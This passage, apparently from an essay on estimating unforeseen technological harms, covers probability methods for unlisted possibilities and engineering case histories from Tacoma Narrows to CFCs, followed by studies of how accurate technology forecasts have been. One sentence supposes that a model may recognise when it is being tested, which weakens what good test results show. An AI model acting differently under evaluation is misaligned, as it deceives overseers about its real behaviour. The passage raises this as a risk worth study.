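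The 6% is a chance per failure, so the company can't tell from it how soon the next failure will come. It covers trivial and disastrous failures alike. It also depends on how the engineers sort the failures. The estimate would be 100% if they gave every failure its own category, and zero if they used two broad categories that both recur. Similarly, the historian's estimate of the chance of a new kind of harm would be 100% if she counted the harm from each of her 20 technologies as unique, and zero if she sorted the harms into accidents, pollution and lost jobs, with several cases of each.

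### When the source changes

All these methods assume that past and future observations come from the same source. Zabell mentions that statisticians used such methods to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew, and later to test whether a newly found poem was his. If he wrote it, the number of words in it that appear nowhere else in his works should be close to the prediction, so a large mismatch would suggest a different author.

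A qualitative change in an AI system is like a change of author. Suppose the engineers recorded the chatbot's failures when it could only answer questions, and the company now lets it issue refunds. It can now make a new kind of mistake, such as paying the wrong customer. The 6% estimate applied to the old chatbot and may be far too low for the new one. Estimates of how often a model will produce a rare output are more reliable when the model doesn't change between testing and release.

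This creates a difficulty for the argument for caution, because calculating a probability from past technologies assumes that AI resembles them, while stressing qualitative change implies that the past is a poor guide. The company could reconcile the two by counting how many of its major upgrades brought a new kind of failure, instead of counting individual failures. But it may have 200 failures on record and only five upgrades, so it would get a more relevant estimate from much less evidence. This is again Knight's problem of choosing a class of similar cases.

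### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford's 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* contains the best-known argument that people regularly overlook important possibilities. Stanford claims, as Votsis summarises in a review of the book, that scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the day supported about as well as the theories they accepted. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, had not considered special relativity.

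Stanford criticizes eliminative inference, in which someone accepts a conclusion because every competitor has failed. The physicist Pierre Duhem had earlier raised the same worry, asking, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou's 2022 seminar notes). Elimination is reliable only if the true answer was probably on the list to begin with. Likewise, a safety team that rules out ten ways a system could fail can reliably declare it safe only if the list probably included the ways it could actually fail.

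Stanford's cases are more troubling than an ordinary oversight because they involve able people who had strong reasons to search for alternatives. But the evidence already supported the ideas these people failed to think of, so the cases do not establish that the alternatives were unforeseeable.

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) denies that the history of science is evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in any particular domain, but still holds that people who trust current theories need evidence that there are none. This seems a fair way to divide the burden of proof for AI too. A general record of people overlooking things doesn't show that a given system has a hidden danger, but a developer who claims to have a complete list of dangers should have some reason to think it's complete. One such reason would be a long record in which new kinds of failure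 have almost stopped appearing, provided that the system and its uses haven't changed.

### What survives a discovery

Suppose someone does hold back some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of, and then she thinks of one. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts from a complete list of possibilities, so it gives her no rule for adding to the list. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed one. If *A* and *B* are two old possibilities that exclude each other, their relative odds should stay the same:

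*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*) = *P*⁺(*A*) / *P*⁺(*B*),

where *P* is her probability before the discovery and *P*⁺ her probability after it. An engineer might think there is a 50% chance that a fault lies in the software, 30% that it lies in the hardware and 20% that the user caused it. She then realises that someone may have tampered with the machine, and gives this 10%. The others shrink to 45%, 27% and 18%, in the same proportions as before. In ordinary updating, people strike out possibilities and scale up the rest. Here they add a possibility and scale down the rest, hence "reverse".

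Under the rule, a surprise leaves most of the engineer's beliefs intact, which would make unforeseen discoveries much less disruptive. The rule doesn't determine how much probability she should assign to the new possibility. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, connected the rule to the earlier statistical work by showing that De Morgan's model satisfies it.

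The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argued in *Beyond Uncertainty* that the promise often fails. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she was working late, and he concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. An affair now seems less likely *compared with* an innocent friendship, although he was aware of both possibilities from the start.

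Steele and Stefánsson also discuss an even simpler example by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads and a lion a 50% chance each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads should stay at 50% because the coin is fair, and the lion should fall below 50%. Reverse Bayesianism would keep the two equally likely, which would push heads below 50% too.

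Defenders could reply that the person in such cases first becomes aware of a possibility, which leaves the old odds unchanged, and then revises those odds as she would for any new evidence. Steele and Stefánsson reject this division as artificial because nothing happens between the two supposed steps to prompt the second. In their view, the old odds stay the same only when the discovery has no bearing on the comparison, and there is no general rule for revising beliefs after a discovery. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also loosened Karni and Vierø's framework by allowing a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities.

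The objection matters for AI because worrying discoveries are likely to be relevant to what developers already believe. Suppose they think a model behaves well in tests either because they trained it well or because the tests were too easy. If they then realise that the model may recognise when they are testing it, they have to reconsider how much the good results showed.

### The reserve for unlisted possibilities

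Some economists doubt that a reserve of probability makes sense. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) argued that people cannot judge the probability of possibilities that no one ever imagines. Steele and Stefánsson partly agree, doubting that anyone can make sense of a category that contains every possibility she has failed to think of. But she can use a vaguer category for whatever she suspects she has left out and may later be able to describe. People often reason this way, as when they allow for "some unusual road incident" on the way to work.

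Steele and Stefánsson also proposed a constraint on the size of the reserve, which they call Awareness Reflection. If a person expects to become more aware of the possibilities, and to be no less rational or informed in other ways, her probability now should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. For example, a developer who expects another year of thought to raise her estimate of the chance of disaster from 1% to 5% should put it at 5% today. Someone who violates the principle will accept a series of bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee a loss. Following it keeps her estimates consistent over time but doesn't ensure that they are accurate.

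A decision also requires some idea of how good or bad the unlisted outcomes are. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a company values a release at +10 if things go in one of the ways it has listed, and values not releasing at 0. It reserves 6% for everything else. If *u* is the average value of the unlisted outcomes, the expected value of the release is

0.94 × 10 + 0.06 × *u*.

This is positive unless *u* is below about −157. So the company should release unless the average unlisted outcome is more than 15 times as bad as the listed ones are good. If it knows nothing about *u*, it can't use the 6% to decide whether to release. Assuming that good and bad surprises cancel out would already be a claim to know something about them. Not releasing may also have unlisted consequences, so strictly *u* is the difference between the unlisted consequences of releasing and those of not releasing.

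Karni and Vierø (2016) developed a theory in which people's choices reveal the value they attach to consequences they cannot imagine. According to Steele and Stefánsson, Karni and Vierø interpret this value as how much a person generally likes being surprised. That is a poor basis for decisions that affect other people, though it may be fine for choosing a film festival.

Steele and Stefánsson would rather look at the record of earlier technologies. Their main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to go ahead in every case she can describe and still refuse, because she thinks the outcomes she hasn't listed would be bad enough. They suggest that she could base this judgement on the unforeseen results of earlier technologies, which they describe as bad disruptions to natural and social systems. This is reasonable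 in principle, but it brings back the historian's problem, since people write more about surprises that did harm. One of the book's own examples is a surprise that favoured the new technology. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, nobody deciding between hydropower and imported coal took climate change into account, but it turned out to be one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower.

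There is one type of decision that the reserve can guide even when good and bad surprises are equally likely. Suppose that the company's 6% is split evenly between outcomes worth +100 and outcomes worth −100. On average these add nothing to the value of the release. But if the company can withdraw the product once a loss reaches 10, the bad half costs only 10 and the reserve is worth

0.06 × (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10) = 2.7.

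The company should be willing to pay up to 2.7 for the ability to withdraw. That figure comes from invented numbers, but the ability to withdraw is worth something whenever some surprises might be bad, because the company will use it only for those. A larger reserve makes it worth more. So someone who knows nothing about the unlisted outcomes still has a reason to watch for them and to keep the ability to withdraw, as long as she would notice the harm in time to stop it. If the harm could be ruinous before anyone noticed, she needs a different decision rule.

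## Case histories of technologies that surprised their makers

Any probability based on past technologies depends on what happened with each one and whether anybody could have foreseen it. Engineers and historians have studied a few cases closely enough to tell, and in most of them somebody had the knowledge needed to predict the harm before it happened. The best candidate for an exception is the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer.

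### Bridges that outgrew their theories

In *The 30 year failure cycle*, Sean Brady summarises a 1977 study of 143 structural accidents by the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker. They picked out a group of failed bridges whose designers had provided all the strength that well-established methods required: the Dee bridge in England (1847), the Tay bridge in Scotland (1879), the Quebec bridge (1907), the Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State (1940) and several box girder bridges around 1970. Sibly and Walker blamed the failures on "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". A factor that had hardly mattered in small bridges of the type became decisive as designers built larger ones.

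Buckling, in which a compressed part bends sideways and gives way, is a good example. It brought down the Dee, Quebec and box girder bridges. The load that crushes a steel strut does not depend on its length, but the load that buckles a slender one is

π²*EI* / *L*²,

where *L* is the length, *E* the stiffness of the steel and *I* a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section. Suppose a strut crushes at 100 tonnes and, at a length of 5 metres, buckles at 400. An engineer who checks only for crushing will get the right answer. At 10 metres the two loads are equal. At 20 metres the strut buckles at 25 tonnes, a quarter of what the engineer expects it to carry. The formula is the same at every length, so a smooth change in size has produced a new kind of failure that someone could have calculated.

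Past success made such failures harder to foresee. The engineer Henry Petroski writes in American Scientist (2004) that a government inspector disliked the Dee bridge's design but passed it because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing safely. The Tay bridge fits this pattern less well. None of its spans was unusually long for the time, and the president of the court of inquiry called it badly designed, badly built and badly maintained.

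### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

The Tacoma Narrows bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of 42 miles per hour. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading authority on suspension bridges. He relied on deflection theory, in which the weight hanging from a long bridge's cables helps hold the deck steady, so the deck needs less stiffening. The theory had worked on several large bridges. According to APS News' *November 7, 1940* (2016), Moisseiff and a colleague argued that the wind would push the bridge only sideways, not up and down.

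A state engineer, Clark Eldridge, had proposed stiffening the deck with open steel trusses 25 feet deep. Moisseiff's cheaper design had solid girders 8 feet deep. The main span was 2,800 feet long and only 39 feet wide, a ratio of 72 to 1 that nobody had tried before. The deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge in New York.

Moisseiff neglected the way a moving deck changes the force of the wind on it. In still air, a deck that starts to twist loses energy and comes to rest, but wind can reverse this. If *θ* is the angle of twist, the motion follows roughly

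*Jθ*″ + (*c* − *w*)*θ*′ + *kθ* = 0,

where *J* is the deck's rotational inertia, *k* its stiffness against twisting, *c* its natural damping, and *w* the strength of the wind's push in the direction in which the deck is already turning. When *w* is less than *c*, a twist dies away. When *w* is greater, each twist is larger than the last until something breaks. Green and Unruh, in *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, call this negative damping. They point to wind-tunnel tests from just after the collapse, in which the damping changed sign at a critical wind speed.

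One explanation of how the wind kept the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisting builds on a model by the engineer Allan Larsen. Each time the twisting deck passes through the level position, a whirl of air forms at its windward edge. Low pressure inside the whirl pulls the edge further the way it is already moving. The whirl then drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed. In a slow wind it takes longer than one full twist to cross, and on balance it slows the deck down. In a faster wind it crosses within one full twist and adds energy. The wind therefore starts to add energy at a speed of roughly four deck widths per twist. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) reports, from measurements made on the day of the collapse, that a full twist took five seconds. For a deck 39 feet wide, this gives a critical speed of about 20 miles per hour, half the speed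 of the wind that destroyed the bridge.

Many textbooks instead blamed resonance, in which an outside force repeatedly pushes a structure at the rate it naturally vibrates. But Green and Unruh note that the wind alone would have produced whirls about once a second, five times as often as the bridge twisted.

Negative damping explains why the twisting grew, but not why it began that morning. The bridge had survived winds of 50 miles per hour in October. Federal investigators thought a slipped cable band had started the twisting, while *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) quotes specialists who consider the question unsettled. Engineers can still recognise a vulnerable design without knowing what will start the twisting. The US government now requires wind-tunnel tests of a model for every bridge built with federal money.

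Designers had once known that wind could destroy suspension bridges. It wrecked several in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling studied those failures before he designed the Brooklyn Bridge. His stiffening worked so well that later designers stopped seeing wind as a serious threat and gradually left the stiffening out. The federal board, whose conclusions Griggs (2022) reprints, found that nobody had realised that forces known to wreck much lighter and shorter bridges would affect such a large one. The engineering professor J. K. Finch wrote, in an article quoted in the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, that these movements were not new and "had simply been forgotten".

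Engineers also gave specific warnings about this bridge. Griggs (2022), in *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, reports that three reviewers approved the design without time to check the stresses, because they trusted Moisseiff. Another reviewer recommended a wider deck. A federal field engineer refused to sign off on the finished bridge, but others overruled him. Workers had already seen the deck move in the wind during construction. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor, then tested models in a wind tunnel, where he occasionally saw them twist, and concluded that this motion would destroy the real bridge. The bridge authority had ordered the steel for one of his remedies when the bridge fell.

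Othmar Ammann, a member of the federal board, concluded instead that structures on a new scale raise problems for which neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide, and that people must accept some failures to make progress. He was right that deflection theory was no guide here, but wind tunnel tests on a model did reveal the danger, so the harm was foreseeable with the methods of 1940.

### A prediction from the pattern

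Sibly and Walker noticed that the major bridge failures they studied came about 30 years apart. They tentatively suggested that this might reflect a communication gap between generations of engineers. Petroski used the pattern to predict another major failure around 2000. He thought the most likely candidate was the cable-stayed bridge, whose spans were growing quickly.

Two new footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris (1999) and the Millennium Bridge in London (2000), swayed so badly that they had to close within days of opening. People push slightly sideways with each step. When a deck begins to sway, they fall into step with it to keep their balance, which makes it sway more. *Self-oscillation* (2011) groups this with the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse because in both cases the structure's own motion produces the force that keeps it moving.

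Again, the effect had precedents. Crowds had made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975 and the Golden Gate Bridge in 1987, but designers of footbridges treated these cases as oddities. Before the Paris bridge opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal dangerous vibrations, but the test missed the problem.

Petroski counted the footbridges as confirming his prediction. This is generous, because he had named a different type of bridge and neither footbridge fell. He also left out the 2007 bridge collapse in Minneapolis, because it was caused by undersized connecting plates rather than a new type of behaviour. His case histories were more useful for understanding how bridges fail than for predicting when the next failure would occur.

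### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

The error came from the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium:

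⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H.

The designers expected lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing. But a fast neutron can split it too:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n.

When a fast enough neutron hits lithium-7, the reaction makes extra tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause another reaction. The incoming neutron needs an energy of nearly 3 million electronvolts, and the fusion of deuterium with tritium releases neutrons of about 14 million. Lithium-7 therefore produces no tritium when slow neutrons hit it, but produces a lot inside an exploding hydrogen bomb.

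Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test spread over 7,000 square miles and reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, report that about 665 islanders were overexposed to radiation. They call Bravo the only American nuclear test that promptly harmed civilians.

The designers could have discovered this reaction beforehand. Laboratories could already produce fast neutrons, and the historian Richard Rhodes reports that Los Alamos had measured how lithium reacts but used a technique that missed this reaction. According to Sonicbomb, a website about nuclear tests and a weaker source, J. Carson Mark, the head of theoretical design at Los Alamos, speculated that the yield might be up to 20% higher than calculated. Even with that allowance, the highest forecast would have been only about 8 megatons, because the calculation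 itself omitted an important reaction.

### Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons

The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped introduce two products that caused worldwide damage, leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Experts predicted the harm from leaded petrol almost immediately, but hardly anyone could have done so for CFCs when he introduced them.

Engines of the early 1920s knocked, meaning that part of the fuel ignited at the wrong moment. In 1921 Midgley's group at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead prevented this. Physicians had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In 1922, before the new petrol went on sale, William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned that it could be a serious menace to public health. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after working on the additive at a New Jersey refinery. In 1925 the Yale physiologist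 Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

Henderson was largely right. An official committee examined about 250 men for several months, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study. Industry paid for most of the research over the following decades. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues linked higher lead levels in children's teeth to lower scores on intelligence tests. By the time the evidence was strong, oil refineries and car makers had come to depend on the additive. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before anyone understands its effects. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

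Clark and Henderson identified the poison, how people would take it in and how slowly it would harm them. That was enough to justify more research or a different additive, even though they predicted ordinary lead poisoning and did not foresee slight losses of intelligence in millions of children.

Midgley's group developed CFCs as refrigerants around 1928. Refrigerators of the time used poisonous or flammable gases, and CFCs were neither. The makers had tested for the dangers they knew about and were right about those.

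In the lower atmosphere CFCs react with almost nothing, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone, the gas that shields living things from much of that light. One cycle of reactions is

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂,
ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

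Whether anyone could have foreseen that CFCs would damage the ozone layer depends on the date. Chemists had shown by 1907 that chlorine helps light to break down ozone, and in 1930 Sydney Chapman explained how ozone forms in the stratosphere. But to predict the harm in 1930, someone would have had to connect these facts with a refrigerant that companies were making in small amounts, and guess that its stability would be the problem. Nobody could detect traces of CFCs in the air until James Lovelock invented a sensitive enough instrument in the late 1950s. Lovelock later found the gases over the Atlantic and wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard, but a year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger.

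Molina and Rowland published their warning 11 years before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, but the hole was another surprise. Researchers, including those who had foreseen the harm, underestimated how fast it would come. They had expected a gradual thinning because their models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles in polar clouds.

The engineers of 1930 could hardly have foreseen the harm from CFCs. By about 1970 scientists could have predicted it, but they did not do so until 1974. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, in time to avoid much worse damage. They had enough time because the harm built up over decades, and they would not have had it with a faster-acting technology.

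### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from an animal tumour virus into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In 1974 Berg and several colleagues called for a voluntary pause in some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions, including sealed laboratories for the riskier experiments and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

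The US government issued detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years. In one test of the original fear, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice rarely became infected, although the virus itself infects them easily. Biologists have since done millions of experiments with recombinant DNA, and nobody has traced an epidemic to an engineered bacterium.

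The precautions may have prevented a disaster, but that explanation became less likely as governments relaxed the rules and no disaster occurred. The people at Asilomar probably overestimated this danger even though they understood the science better than anyone, so experts can overestimate risks too.

Recombinant DNA may also be a counterexample to the claim that every new technology brings some serious harm its makers did not foresee. Engineered bacteria have produced human insulin since the early 1980s without causing such harm. However, an 18-year-old died in an American gene therapy trial in 1999, and several children in a French trial later developed leukaemia. The strength of the counterexample depends partly on whether gene therapy counts as the same technology.

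### Why people fail to foresee

The sociologist Robert Merton listed five causes of unanticipated consequences in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). People may not know the relevant facts. They may make an error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They may care so much about an immediate interest that they ignore later effects. They may feel bound by basic values to act whatever the results. A prediction may also change what people do, so that it no longer comes true.

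Most of the cases fit at least one of these causes. The designers of suspension bridges repeated what had worked, and the sellers of leaded petrol had an immediate interest in selling it. The fears before Asilomar may have helped prevent what people feared. Of these causes, only ignorance could make a consequence unforeseeable, and Merton noted that people often act without full information because time and energy are scarce. The designers of Castle Bravo lacked knowledge that better measurement would have given them. Merton declined to draw a general conclusion about whether social planning is possible.

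Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain surprises are unavoidable in technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled if one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department usually doesn't need to be fixed immediately. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected it to have a serious accident eventually, however well people ran it.

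His main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was manageable alone, but together they destroyed much of the reactor's core.

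Arithmetic makes Perrow's point plausible. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Engineers can test every part but not every combination of failures, and adding safety devices creates more combinations.

Some combinations of failures are more likely than others, and a dangerous one often appears first in a milder form. In 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and escaped serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned that the mistake could be much worse at another plant, but the operators at Three Mile Island did not get new instructions in time. So even Perrow's main example was largely foreseeable. Other researchers point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and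 tightly coupled but have run for long periods with few major accidents. Perrow could reply that "eventually" allows for such periods, but this makes his claim hard to test.

### Emergence in other sciences

Sibly and Walker's pattern is an example of what Steinhardt called emergence. He had only four examples from machine learning, so in an appendix he examined how common emergence is in other sciences, to form a reasonable expectation before considering AI.

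Steinhardt found examples in physics, economics and computing, and especially in biology. A few ants wander and starve, while a large number form a self-sustaining colony. Haemoglobin carries oxygen efficiently because of a complex structure that a small molecule cannot have. Even the simple eye of a fruit fly needs about 16,000 cells. In computing, operating systems appeared only when machines became so fast that people could no longer manage the tasks by hand. Steinhardt concluded that we should expect emergence by default in machine learning. He thought biology was the closest comparison, because evolution and training both produce complicated systems from simple parts. The survey changed his mind about as much as his four original examples had.

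The survey shows that emergence is widespread, but it is weak evidence of how often emergence occurs, because Steinhardt looked for cases where a change in quantity led to a qualitative change and did not count cases where it didn't. He also did not ask whether anyone had predicted the changes, and few of them did any harm. The comparison with biology also gives some grounds for optimism about prediction, since Steinhardt drew on biology for his view that experimental findings generalize well. He suggested that quick, controlled experiments are the key to finding regularities, and they are much easier to do on neural networks than on economies.

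### Early warnings and false alarms

The best-known collection of technological harms is *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The first contains 14 case studies, including asbestos, CFCs and mad cow disease, and the second adds 20 more, including leaded petrol. Typically, a long time passed between a credible warning and effective action. For instance, a British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban on asbestos until 1999.

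These cases are evidence against the strongest reading of premise 1, since a harm that someone warned about was foreseeable. But they don't show that warnings are usually right, because the agency mostly chose technologies that had turned out to be harmful. Its editors looked for false alarms to include in the first volume but reported finding no suitable examples.

For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted only four, in which regulators had acted against a risk that turned out not to be real: the swine flu epidemic expected in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease of maize. They put most of the others into categories such as real risks, cases where "the jury is still out", and alarms that had not led to regulation. They concluded that false alarms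 are rare compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them is misplaced.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. An unresolved case may yet prove to be a false alarm. An alarm that regulators ignored is irrelevant to whether they overreact, but it matters a great deal for working out how often warnings are wrong. The 88 cases were also disputed examples, not a sample of all warnings, so four out of 88 isn't the rate of false alarms. Some of the case studies were written by people with a stake in the story. Joe Farman, who helped to discover the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs, and Needleman co-wrote the one on leaded petrol. Both knew their subjects extremely well, but they were not neutral judges of whether earlier warnings had deserved attention.

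Studying only the products that caused harm can make warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new products cause serious harm, and that someone warned early about 18 of those 20 and about 196 of the 980 harmless ones. A historian who studies only the harmful products will find that warnings preceded 90% of the disasters. But only 18 of the 214 products that attracted a warning, or about 8%, were harmful. It might still be right to investigate all 214 if investigations are inexpensive and the harm is severe, but a regulator who banned them all would ban 196 harmless products to stop 18 harmful ones.

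Case histories are much better evidence of what can happen, and how, than of how often it happens. A single well-documented collapse proves that competent engineers can miss a serious danger, and the details help others look for similar dangers. A company about to build a much larger AI system, for example, could ask which of its safety methods have only ever worked on small ones. To find out how often new technologies bring unforeseen harms, researchers would have to choose the technologies and record people's predictions about them before knowing how any of them turned out.

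## How well forecasts of technology and of AI have scored

Some researchers have measured how often technical progress jumps ahead of its past trend, and others have collected old forecasts and checked how many came true. These studies use samples, so they can provide rates, though the rates depend a good deal on how the researchers chose and scored the cases. Nobody seems to have done such a study of harms.

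### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts, a research group, wanted to know whether AI might improve very suddenly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 technological trends, such as the longest bridge span and the fastest message across the Atlantic. The group started from about ninety suggestions of sudden change, some of which came from questions it posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019).

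The group measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / (past yearly rate) − years since the last value.

Suppose a record stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later someone raises it to 800. At the old rate, that increase of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value plainly departed from it.

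Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused these jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a material that superconducts at unusually high temperatures.

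The 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" jump in 12 of the 50 technologies in a different sample. It supposes that a third of those 12 might pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of the sample. Within a single trend, such jumps made up an average of 1.4% of new data points but contributed 14% of the total progress.

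Two of the 38 trends tracked AI, and neither jumped by as much as ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was a few years ahead of the trend in its competition, but that trend covered only two years.

A jump in a record can also be predictable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and as soon as they had the range to cross the Atlantic, the speed record for crossing it had to jump. Grace points out that someone who watched both trends could have predicted this. Nuclear weapons brought one of the largest jumps in the collection, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive power per unit of weight, yet Szilard had seen the possibility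 twelve years before the first bomb.

Important changes can also happen without a clear jump. The printing press, Postman's favourite example, did not produce a robust one. It more clearly affected the rate of growth, cutting the doubling time of book production from 104 years to 43. AI Impacts therefore measured how often records jump, not how often technologies change society in ways nobody expected. But Grace noticed that sharp changes in the rate of growth coincided with jumps in 14 of the 15 trends that had such changes. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds up, a jump is a warning that the old trend may no longer be a good guide.

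### Checking old predictions

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported how eight experts rated the list. The ratings ran from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to "What?", for a baffling one (Muehlhauser, 2017). About 45 of the 100 predictions passed, with an average rating of "Okay" or better.

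The experts gave some of their highest ratings to business computing and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of their lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the predictions in computing and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggested that computers were easier to predict because their capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 while their cost fell.

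Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they would accept even bets "give or take a factor of five". That allows odds of up to 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. They must have given the first 100 higher probabilities still, which counts against a milder reading that Muehlhauser considered.

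In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) drew on a project that had analysed 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. They counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's time span, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would pass if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods gave the most accurate dates. Events came early about as often as late.

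Carie Mullins, a co-author of that study, later extended it to population, the economy and other subjects in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Mullins checked 435 forecasts of at least ten years and found no such decline over time. Forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 36% of the time, slightly more often than those of ten. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion only 16%. This comparison is limited evidence in favor of trends, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report. That report predicted, for example, that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

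*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the most favourable result. Kott and Perconti took 81 predictions about 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer, and had ten senior US Army scientists score each from 0 to 1 for accuracy. The average was 0.76, with 0.87 for predictions about sensors, computing and communication and 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and other physical technologies. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) still puts the accuracy at 76% or better.

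They judged the predictions leniently, counting a predicted system as real if anyone in a technologically developed country had tested a finished version, put it on sale or used it experimentally. They left out vague predictions. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, which could have made some predictions look bolder than they were.

| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result |
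|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Good average rating from eight experts | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts from a project covering 300 | Event near the predicted date | about 38% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, on six subjects | Event near the predicted date | 30–41% by subject, but 18% for the economy |
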